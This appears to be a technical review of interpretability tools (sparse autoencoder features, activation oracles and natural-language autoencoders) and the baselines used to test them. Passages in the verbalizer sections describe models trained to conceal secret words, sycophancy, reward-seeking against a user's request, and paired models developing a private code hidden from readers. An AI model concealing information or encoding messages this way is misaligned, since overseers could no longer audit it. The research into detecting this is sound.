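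Even the better-chosen features only matched word counts and did slightly worse than a language model reading the text. On this test, a single SAE feature gave an observer no information beyond what was already in the text. The test may have been unusually easy for word counts, because one language model wrote the texts with a concept and another wrote the ordinary negatives, so differences in style could distinguish them. But the SAE features could have picked up the same differences. A single feature may also be too narrow for some concepts. *MAxBench* (2026), a more recent benchmark, varies the number of features it uses for each concept.

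AxBench also tested steering, where prompting scored 0.894 out of 2 and SAE features scored 0.165. In reply, Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the published feature descriptions with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. To do this, they found features whose activity matched the tags on users' posts. With these labels, SAE features steered Gemma about as well as LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, but not as well as prompting.

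Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags in each run, so their result applies to features with unusually good labels, not to any concept a user might choose. The result supports the view that bad descriptions were a large part of the problem. They didn't test detection, so their result doesn't change the tie with word counts.

### Deleting words instead of features

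A detector can also help remove a concept. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced SHIFT, a method that removes unwanted SAE features from a classifier. They tested it on short biographies of nurses and professors. In the training data, all the biographies of one profession were about women and all those of the other were about men, so a classifier could learn gender instead of profession. In the test data, gender and profession were unrelated.

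SHIFT first finds the features with the largest effect on the classifier. A person then looks at what each feature responds to and marks the ones unrelated to profession, which the method sets to zero. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* repeats the experiment on the same small model and compares SHIFT with deleting pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the training texts. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of gender and profession.

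| Classifier | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased data | 63% | not given |
| 55 gender features removed | 88.5% | 76% |
| Only the 10 earliest of these removed | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 removed | 84% | 58.5% |
| Gendered words deleted, same layer as SHIFT | 86.5% | not given |
| Gendered words deleted, first layer | 93.7% | 89.2% |

SHIFT reached 93% with further training after the features were removed, the same as a classifier trained on unbiased data. Deleting words, which requires no SAE, did about as well. The ten earliest features also accounted for most of SHIFT's effect. They come from the token embeddings, before the model has processed any context, so they can respond only to individual words.

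This makes the biographies a weak test of SAEs, because a method that recognised only gendered words would have passed. The post does not conclude that SHIFT is a bad method, and it notes promising results on more complex datasets. SHIFT also has the advantage, which the table doesn't measure, that someone reading a list of influential features might discover that gender is the problem. Someone who deletes gendered words has to know that already.

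### Marks and Nanda on sparse probes

Marks, who works at Anthropic, disputed what the DeepMind result showed about SAEs. Marks argued that even if an SAE broke every hidden state into understandable concepts and left nothing out, a sparse probe on those concepts might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, so a negative result would count against interpretability in general, not SAEs in particular.

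Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that people want to detect harmful intent, so it counts against SAEs if linear probes can detect it and SAEs cannot. Nanda would have been satisfied if SAE probes had come close to linear probes, but thought a large gap suggested that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because they were poor SAEs or because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model. Nanda also said that this experiment was only part of the evidence behind the team's decision, along with several failed applications and known defects of SAEs.

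Marks is right that a sparse probe can lose for reasons unrelated to the SAE's quality. The "living room" feature is better evidence for Nanda's side because it shows that a particular feature was narrower than its description. Marks would also accept a test in which people use their understanding of the features to decide which ones a probe may use. Kantamneni and colleagues ran a similar test in which a language model discarded irrelevant features, and the gains were small.

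A reader of the DeepMind post objected that the label "harmful" comes from people, and that the model may use a slightly different concept. An SAE might find the model's concept and therefore score worse than a probe trained to find the human one. The reader suggested testing whether the features predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request, which would be a better test of the features as explanations.

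### Looking for unknown concepts

Every test so far started with a concept someone had already chosen. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are better suited to finding concepts nobody has thought of. They cite a method that trains an SAE on numerical representations of texts such as news headlines, selects the features that best predict an outcome such as the number of clicks, and has a language model describe those features. Each description becomes a hypothesis, for instance that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. These hypotheses were statistically significant more often than those from topic models, short word sequences or prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

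Unreliable features are less of a problem when researchers use them only to suggest concepts. Researchers can then label the texts for a suggested concept directly and check whether it predicts the outcome, without using the feature again. If the feature's description is wrong, the resulting hypothesis fails that check.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts does not explain all the evidence, however. Kantamneni and colleagues found full stops in the ChatGPT texts without looking for them, and logistic regression could have led to the same discovery because the texts already had labels to train on. Logistic regression gives a single overall direction, while an SAE offers many separate features to inspect. The headline study also compared SAEs with text-only methods, but its aim was to learn about headlines and readers, not to explain a language model's output.

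Peng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, of how a model writes rhyming couplets, as an example of using features to explain outputs. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended with that word. Experiments that changed the model's internal features supported the conclusion that it had planned the rhyme. A reader of the first line might well have guessed "rabbit", but the finished couplet doesn't show whether the model chose the word at the start of the second line or at the end.

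## Sparse autoencoder features against random and word-lookup controls

A feature can help explain an output only if its description is right. A large dictionary has a million features, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers have language models write and score the descriptions.

### Describing and scoring a feature

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced the method at OpenAI in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applying it to neurons in a model's feedforward layers. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes the steps. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and give GPT-4 the 20 texts on which a neuron was most active, along with its activation on each token. GPT-4 writes a short description. In a separate run, GPT-4 gets only the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of an evaluation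 text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

In this invented example, the description is "ice and melting".

| Token | Actual activation | Predicted from the description | Predicted from a lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ice | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| melted | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| slowly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The actual activations and the description's predictions both average 3. The products of their deviations from this average, taken token by token, sum to 52. The squared deviations sum to 44 and 68, so the correlation is 52/√(44 × 68) = 0.95.

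The last column comes from a token lookup table, which stores the neuron's average activation on each token in other texts and ignores context. Its correlation is 32/√(44 × 24) = 0.98. The description scored well but predicted no better than this table. The description could do better only if the neuron's response depended on context, for instance if the neuron responded to ice on roads but not to ice cream.

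Later researchers mostly use classification instead. In detection scoring, a language model reads the description and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million features for $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

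A description can score well on a classification test even if it is too broad. Suppose a feature responds only to ice on roads, its description is "ice", and the test mixes 50 passages that activate the feature with 50 random ones. All of the first 50 mention ice and hardly any of the others do, so the description scores close to 100%, although the feature doesn't respond to ice cream or ice hockey.

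### How many features are word detectors

Most of the 2023 descriptions scored poorly. OpenAI reported scores of at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of the model's 307,200 neurons, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the best-scoring 0.6%. Neurons were active in 64% of the cases where their descriptions implied they would be, and the descriptions accounted for only half of the actual activations. The paper also found no evidence that these neurons causally affected how the model handled the concepts described.

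Bills and colleagues used the token lookup table as a baseline. By comparing neurons with the table, they also found many that did more than respond to particular words, including some that responded to similes.

SAEs were meant to improve on neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, but many SAE features mainly detect particular words. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) studied a published SAE for GPT-2 small, partly by running the model on one token at a time and recording which features responded. They estimate that 35 to 45% of the features mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They attribute this to SAEs learning to minimise their average error on ordinary text, where some short phrases are over a million times as common as others. A hidden state also depends heavily on the last few tokens, so memorising common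 phrases greatly reduces the error.

Other counts differ widely because they use other definitions. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) puts the share in GPT-2 small at 1.48%. It counts a feature only if one word and its variants dominate the 20 tokens that activate it most and the feature passes three criteria at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests the features that ranked highest in a search for reasoning features, which may not be typical. It finds that 30 to 78% of them, depending on the model, layer and dataset, have more than half of their activation on 30 tokens.

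The strict count is probably too low for an observer who can read the text, since a feature that responds to any of 30 words may add little to a word list. But a word detector isn't a faulty feature, because the model has to represent the word it is processing.

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to build the lookup table into the SAE:

ĥ = Dz + c + T(t)

Here T(t) is a learned vector for the current token t, added to the usual reconstruction. The table accounts for the token itself, so the features can represent context. In these SAEs, fewer than 5% of features responded to any single token. The SAEs also needed about 25% fewer active features for the same reconstruction quality. In a small blind comparison, the average complexity of features in a TopK SAE rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning).

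### Models with random weights

A lookup table tests only for words. Heap and colleagues tested how well an SAE can score when the model has learned nothing, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and randomised copies of them. Some copies had the weights from before training. In others, the researchers replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the input and output tables. As another control, they ran the trained model with fresh random noise in place of every token's starting vector, so that no word had a consistent vector.

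For each SAE, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model described 100 features and scored the descriptions. In the largest Pythia model, the fuzzing results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Reconstruction quality was also broadly similar for trained and randomised models. The gap in description scores was larger in small models. An earlier study of one-layer transformers had found that such scores separated trained from random models well.

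The overlap may occur because random layers preserve much of the structure of the text. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare in the input, so the pattern it produces in the hidden states is rare too, and an SAE can give it a feature. The description "the word *serendipitous*" would then correctly predict that feature's activations. This may not happen with other kinds of data. An earlier study using chess games, where useful concepts aren't necessarily rare, found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

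The measure that did separate trained from random language models was the entropy of a feature's activation across tokens. If pₜ is the share of the activation that falls on token t, then

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Using this measure, Heap and colleagues found that features in trained models, unlike those in randomised ones, become less tied to single tokens in later layers. But high entropy isn't enough to validate a feature, because the noise control also had consistently high entropy. A feature would need both to respond to varied words and to have a description that predicts when it responds.

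### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They started with artificial data because nobody knows the true features of a real model. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial hidden state by adding about 20 of them with random strengths. They trained four SAE designs on these data, each with the correct number of features and the correct number active at once.

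When all the true features were equally common, three of the designs reconstructed about two thirds of the variation in the data (an explained variance of about 0.67) but found almost none of the true directions. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, explained variance was about 0.71 for all four designs. TopK found 43% of the directions and the others found 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its data well without finding the right features.

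For the test on real hidden states, from Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained three baselines alongside ordinary SAEs:

- The frozen decoder keeps every feature's direction at its random starting value and learns only when each feature should be active.
- The frozen encoder makes each feature respond to a random direction and learns only its threshold and what it adds to the reconstruction.
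- The soft-frozen decoder lets the directions move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features per token. The description score is the accuracy of a language model that uses the description to classify 50 activating and 50 random passages. Probing uses the single best feature for a concept, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing test replaces the feature values for one entity with those for another, such as "Paris" with "Tokyo". Its score averages how often the model then places Paris in Japan and how often it still gives French as the language spoken there.

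| SAE | Explained variance | Description score | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | not given | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | above 0.7 for about 30% of features | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write that the baselines match trained SAEs. No single baseline matches them on every metric, and the summary takes its figures from different baselines. Across models, layers and designs, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The gaps are still small for metrics that are supposed to separate learned features from random ones. On probing, for example, the frozen decoder scored 0.19 above chance and the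 trained SAE 0.22.

An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on the editing test, because it would fail one half and pass the other, so the frozen decoder's 0.554 is poor. At a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so near-ties there provide little evidence about the baselines.

The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its similarity limit of 0.8 suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that start. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction would be nearly perpendicular to almost any real concept's direction, so each feature can partly align with a concept. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers the possible alignment to about 0.31. Probing scores dropped only from 0.659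 to 0.637, and editing scores from 0.728 to 0.681, so most of the performance didn't depend on the extra freedom allowed by the looser limit.

The other two baselines train only one half of the SAE, and all three use the hidden states of a trained model, so some of their features may well track real concepts. With 73,728 features to choose from, a few will also match any given concept by chance.

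SAEs whose directions stay close to random can get good description scores, as can SAEs trained on random models, so a high score doesn't prove that a feature is genuine. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of SAEs.

### Features that miss their own concept

The usual description scores also don't measure how often a feature fails to respond when it should, as in the example of ice on roads. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this directly by giving a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, without any description of the feature, and asking for ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

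In a test of an SAE with a million features for Gemma 2 2B, most features did well. But of the 1,347 features with description scores of at least 0.9, 82 responded to no more than half of the new passages meant to imitate their real examples, and 23 to no more than a fifth. Poor imitations don't seem to be the reason. In a blind test, people rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

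Those 82 features are only 6% of the well-described ones, but the true share may be higher. Tian and colleagues had to exclude 79% of the features they sampled because the features were too rare or didn't respond reliably to shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity was also lower in wider SAEs. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one, so that a "math" feature stays inactive when an "algebra" feature is active. The model may therefore be processing mathematics even when its "math" feature is inactive.

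### Better tests and accounts based on weights

Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design train the three frozen baselines on the same data, repeat the training with several random seeds and report the gap on each metric separately. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised models and measures of how abstract the features are. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) builds a word control into the judging. A language model reads ten passages that strongly activate a feature, and the feature passes only if one concept fits at least six of them and no rule about words or formatting would be enough to explain them. This is stricter than an ordinary description score, although it still depends on passages that activate the feature.

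*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to describe a feature from its decoder direction alone, without example passages. The best version agreed with published descriptions for 56% of a broad sample of well-described features. But those descriptions, like the ones used for training, came from activating passages, so the method could learn to reproduce their mistakes. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove a description correct.

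Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use only the weights of the SAE and the model. For each feature they compute two scores for every token in the vocabulary:

input score = e · (token's input vector)
output score = norm(d) · (token's output vector)

Here e is the direction the encoder uses to detect the feature, and d is the direction the decoder adds to the hidden state. The input score shows which words activate the feature. The output score is the logit lens applied to the feature, and shows which words the feature makes more likely. Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top tokens form a coherent group, such as "ice", "frozen" and "refrigerated".

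About 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B were semantic by output score. These shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer. The pattern across layers changed less than the shares did when they varied the cutoffs. In Llama 3.1 8B, features in early layers mostly recognised input words, and features in late layers mostly promoted output words.

Liu and Deng also switched off semantic features while the model was running. In 88 to 100% of pairs, depending on the test, this changed the score of the feature's top token more than switching off a non-semantic feature of matched size did. Some of this difference follows from how they chose the features, because a direction that lines up with a token's output vector will raise that token's score unless later layers cancel the effect. The result is still causal evidence, which the passages that activate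 a feature can't provide on their own.

Features that don't line up with any group of words may still affect where later tokens attend. To estimate whether a feature can do this, Liu and Deng also multiply its decoder direction by the query and key matrices of the next layer's attention heads. This influence peaked in the middle layers. A word lookup or a summary of the feature's activating passages might not reveal it.

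## Activations described in words by a second model

An SAE feature is only as readable as its description, and a description can score well but still be wrong. Verbalizers are models that describe the hidden states of another model, the target, without using a dictionary of features. Their sentences are easy to read, but it is hard to tell where the information in them came from. The hidden state may have contained it, the verbalizer may have worked it out from input text preserved in the hidden state, or the verbalizer may have learned it in its own training.

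### What goes in and what comes out

| Verbalizer | Input | Output | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | One hidden state, inserted into a new prompt | A continuation of that prompt | None, if the verbalizer is a copy of the target |
| LatentQA-style tuning | The hidden states of all tokens at one layer, and a question | An answer | Questions and answers about conversations |
| Activation oracle | One or more hidden states, their layer number and a question | An answer | The same, plus classification and predicting nearby text |
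| Natural-language autoencoder | One hidden state and a fixed instruction | A few short paragraphs of description | Rebuilding the hidden state from the description |

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs the target on a source prompt and saves the hidden state at one position. A second run uses a different prompt, such as "Tell me facts about X", and replaces the hidden state at X with the saved one. The model then continues as usual. In one example, the saved states came from the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. States from early layers produced text about Great Britain, later ones about the Great Depression, and the last about Alexander.

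The second prompt contains none of the source text, so information from that text can reach the answer only through the inserted hidden state. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues point out that the layers after the insertion can also add information. A correct answer therefore shows only that the model could produce it from the hidden state, not that the hidden state contained it.

Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced LatentQA in 2024. They fine-tuned a model to answer questions about a conversation from hidden states instead of text. In one training example, the user asks for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the model learns to answer that the assistant presents such paradoxes.

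Activation oracles use the same format with more varied training. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the instructions an assistant was following, yes/no classification of texts, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after those that supplied the hidden states. The oracle's prompt has a placeholder for each hidden state v. After the second layer, the software rescales v to the length of the placeholder's own hidden state h and adds it:

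h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 20), then v is rescaled to (0, 5) and the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The rescaling lets the oracle accept vectors of very different lengths, including the difference between two models' hidden states.

A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) trains without question-and-answer pairs. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the target at Anthropic. One copy, the describer, turns a hidden state h into text. The other, the rebuilder, turns the text back into a vector ĥ. Their measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

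FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average hidden state, so a rebuilder that always returned h̄ would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. Untrained copies produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both the describer and the rebuilder on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the source text, which brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the describer for texts that the rebuilder could use, and the FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

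### Answering without the hidden states

In early results, Patchscopes did significantly better than probes on 6 of 12 tests of factual and common-sense knowledge, and about as well on 5 others, without any training data. Li and colleagues asked whether a method needs hidden states to do well on tests like these.

The test used six categories of fact from the earlier evaluations, such as the sport an athlete plays or the company that makes a product. The target and the verbalizer were copies of the same model. For the baseline, another copy received the input text and the question but no hidden states. The table gives average accuracy.

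| Model | Patchscopes | LatentQA-style tuning | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The Llama results varied by task, which the averages don't show. The tuned verbalizer beat the text-only model on athletes' positions (0.66 against 0.59) and sports (0.84 against 0.76), but did worse on the country a food comes from (0.45 against 0.58). The scoring also favoured the verbalizers, because an answer had to appear within 20 tokens, which penalised the wordier text-only model, and because Patchscopes got one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer.

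To find out how much of the input survives in the hidden states, Li and colleagues trained a separate Llama model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from hidden states. They reconstructed the test inputs from layer 15 and gave an ordinary Llama only the reconstructed text and the question. With hidden states from every token, the ordinary Llama's accuracy averaged 0.64, the same as the tuned verbalizer's. With a single hidden state, the reconstructions were much worse, and even the better of two reconstruction models led to an average of only about 0.3, somewhat below Patchscopes. A verbalizer could therefore have reached the tuned model's scores just by recovering the input, which researchers call text inversion, though the experiment doesn't prove that the tuned model did this.

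*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses the same two steps as a method. One model reconstructs text from a hidden state without seeing any question, and another answers questions from that text alone, so a reader can at least inspect what the answer was based on.

### When the two models have learned different facts

A better test uses facts that only the target has learned. Li and colleagues invented people, each with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on biographies of these people. The verbalizer then had to name the attributes from the target's hidden states on a prompt that contained only the person's name.

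When the attributes were typical for the names, the tuned Llama verbalizer got the country right 72% of the time, compared with 36% for a text-only model. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, the verbalizer's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. Its answers also matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. In a third version, with made-up names and attributes, both the tuned verbalizer and Patchscopes scored 0.00 in every category.

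Li and colleagues then trained the verbalizer on the made-up facts as well. Its accuracy averaged 0.24 when the target had learned the facts and 0.27 when it had not. A verbalizer that reported only what the target had learned would have scored zero in the second case. Guessing accounts for part of both figures, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but a target that had never encountered those values could not have supplied them.

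Broader training seems to help. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled test, and their oracles reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5 and about 14% on open-weight models, where untrained verbalizers reached about 5%. A text containing only a name can't explain that gain. However, the open-weight models themselves correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people, so anyone who could question the models directly would have had little use for the oracle.

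### Secrets and identical text

Verbalizers are more useful when the target model won't answer. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on secret-keeping models built by Cywiński and colleagues, using prompts that asked for the secret directly. The oracles named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. On the encoded instruction, they scored 59%, compared with 52% for the other internal methods. They matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three kinds of secret.

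Torrielli and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a description can depend on the target model and not only on the text. They trained three versions of each of four base models, one to conceal the word "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". They then applied NLAs that had been trained only on the original models. The three versions of each base model processed identical prompts, which contained none of the words. At positions in these prompts, the NLA named the version's own word 12 to 25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. Text inversion would have produced the same description for all three versions. As with other planted behaviours, the words may still have been easier to read from the activations than a secret learned in ordinary training.

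In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found that oracles did much worse on ordinary reasoning when the text was held fixed. They gave Qwen3 32B problems with and without a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool, and collected 54 neutral phrases that occurred in its reasoning either way, such as "That means we only need to". For 53 of them, the oracle gave the same verdict whether or not the problem was complete, and it never identified what was missing.

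In another of their tests, the oracle was asked to explain why a model was about to change course in its reasoning. It outperformed a model given only the nearby text. But when the researchers edited an earlier step to change the reason, every correct new answer repeated a keyword from just before the tokens whose hidden states the oracle received. The oracle did better at detecting interference. At one strength of steering towards pirate speech, it reported a change while a model given the output found none.

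Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, blame part of this record on the tests. On a task about sycophancy (shaping answers to please the user), one oracle's accuracy was 0.50 because it defaulted to "no", but its relative scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.83. Scoring by accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Jakkli and colleagues also measured AUROC on their sycophancy task and got 0.60, although from only 20 transcripts. The number of hidden states also affects performance. When explaining changes of course, an oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 with one hidden state. With fifty, it averaged 2.10, which was better than a copy of the target model reading the full text.

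Bauer and colleagues also improved the training. They wrote questions about the rest of a model's reasoning, choosing ones that would be hard to answer from the text so far. They supplied hidden states from several layers, trained on text the target model wrote, and made the inserted vectors stronger. These changes raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. Oracles they trained for narrow tasks matched linear probes but never clearly beat them.

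Repeated sampling can provide the measure of confidence that an oracle's answer lacks. On the secret-word task, Bauer and colleagues kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed. This raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded about four fifths of the items. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that if an auditor can list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one works even better.

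### Descriptions that rebuild the hidden state

An NLA isn't given a question, so it can't guess an answer from one, and its training scores each description. Descriptions became more informative over training on all five tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran, though sometimes only slightly. They acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five, so the tests compare NLAs with each other and don't measure what an NLA adds beyond reading the input.

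They also edited descriptions to see whether the target's behaviour would change to match. For the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout a description and changed related words too. They rebuilt hidden states from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the target's hidden state. Claude Opus 4.6 stopped using "rabbit", and about half the attempts gave the intended rhyme. This edit might simply have promoted the word "mouse", but the edit in a second experiment didn't name any number the model could answer with. In that experiment, a prompt rewarded the model for even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. These results show that the rebuilder can turn words into directions that affect the output. They are weaker evidence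 that the original description was accurate, since a wrong description could also yield an effective direction.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong property, because a description can identify a hidden state while describing it wrongly. Suppose a text is about an orange cake and the description mentions a lemon cake. If the rebuilder returns nearly the same vector for "lemon cake" as for "orange cake", training provides no incentive to correct the error.

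*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how often this happens in a released NLA for Qwen 2.5 7B. The NLA's descriptions rebuilt the hidden states well, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto then replaced 1,517 specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time, and only about 2% of the replacements noticeably changed the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the hidden state only 28% of the time. But the score survived paraphrasing and collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the general subject and hardly on the details.

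Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic similarly found that claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. They place more trust in claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, which were more often true.

A describer and rebuilder that train together could also develop a private code. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on artificial data, where the true content was known exactly. The rebuilder relied on false claims in the descriptions to reconstruct the activations. With an independently trained rebuilder, the share of false claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect. Anthropic's much larger NLAs showed little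 sign of a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

More training does not reliably make descriptions more truthful. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, report that the standard training method makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat as training continued. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that two abilities, dating a book and revealing the steps behind a maths answer, declined after the first 100 training steps even as reconstruction improved. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate,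 but rewarding them throughout made the descriptions vague.

Bazzani and Mossing also measured how much the descriptions help particular observers. Qwen3-8B had to infer a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. With almost all of the 32 prompts, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few of its own hidden states than when it read the text. The descriptions therefore contained something that Qwen could not report from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen with the descriptions. A sufficiently capable model could infer the information from the text, so an auditor with access to Opus might gain little from the NLA.

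### Models trained to explain themselves

If a model has privileged access to its own workings, it should learn to explain them better than another model can. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested this by training several explainer models on the same target. The explainers first learned to describe SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B from the features' directions. A language model graded how well their descriptions agreed with published ones.

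| Explainer | Agreement, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with its hidden states first aligned to the target's | 74.1 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 |

The explainers clearly learned more from training than a lookup would provide. The target also learned from fewer examples, reaching 71% of its final score with 0.8% of the training features, compared with 35% for Qwen. But an earlier Llama model did just as well, and aligning the hidden states closed most of the gap for the 70B model. A good part of the advantage therefore seems to come from similar hidden states, which a closely related model can also have.

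In two further tests, the explainers predicted what Qwen3 8B would output after an intervention. The first test replaced some of its hidden states with those from another input. Qwen predicted the exact output 64.0% of the time, and a Llama model with the same training did so 54.1% of the time. The second removed a hint such as "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question, and the two models scored 83.4% and 58.1%. Before training, Qwen scored 8.9%.

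The gap on hints is good evidence that a model can learn to predict its own behaviour better than a different model of similar size can. The explainers saw only text, so the gap is not evidence about reading hidden states. A copy of Qwen can estimate how Qwen would answer without the hint by trying the question. Anyone able to run the target model could also delete the hint and observe the answer directly.

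### Controls for testing a verbalizer

A correct answer can reach a verbalizer by several routes, and no single baseline closes them all. A convincing test would include these controls:

- Give the full text and the question to an ordinary copy of the verbalizer, and also to the strongest model an auditor could use.
- Run the trained verbalizer without hidden states, since its training may have changed what it will answer.
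- Present the same tokens with different internal states, either by changing the earlier context or by fine-tuning the target.
- Use facts that the target has learned and the verbalizer hasn't, and then the reverse.
- Compare the verbalizer with a linear probe, and with asking the target directly.
- For an NLA, change individual claims and repeat the reconstruction with an independent rebuilder.

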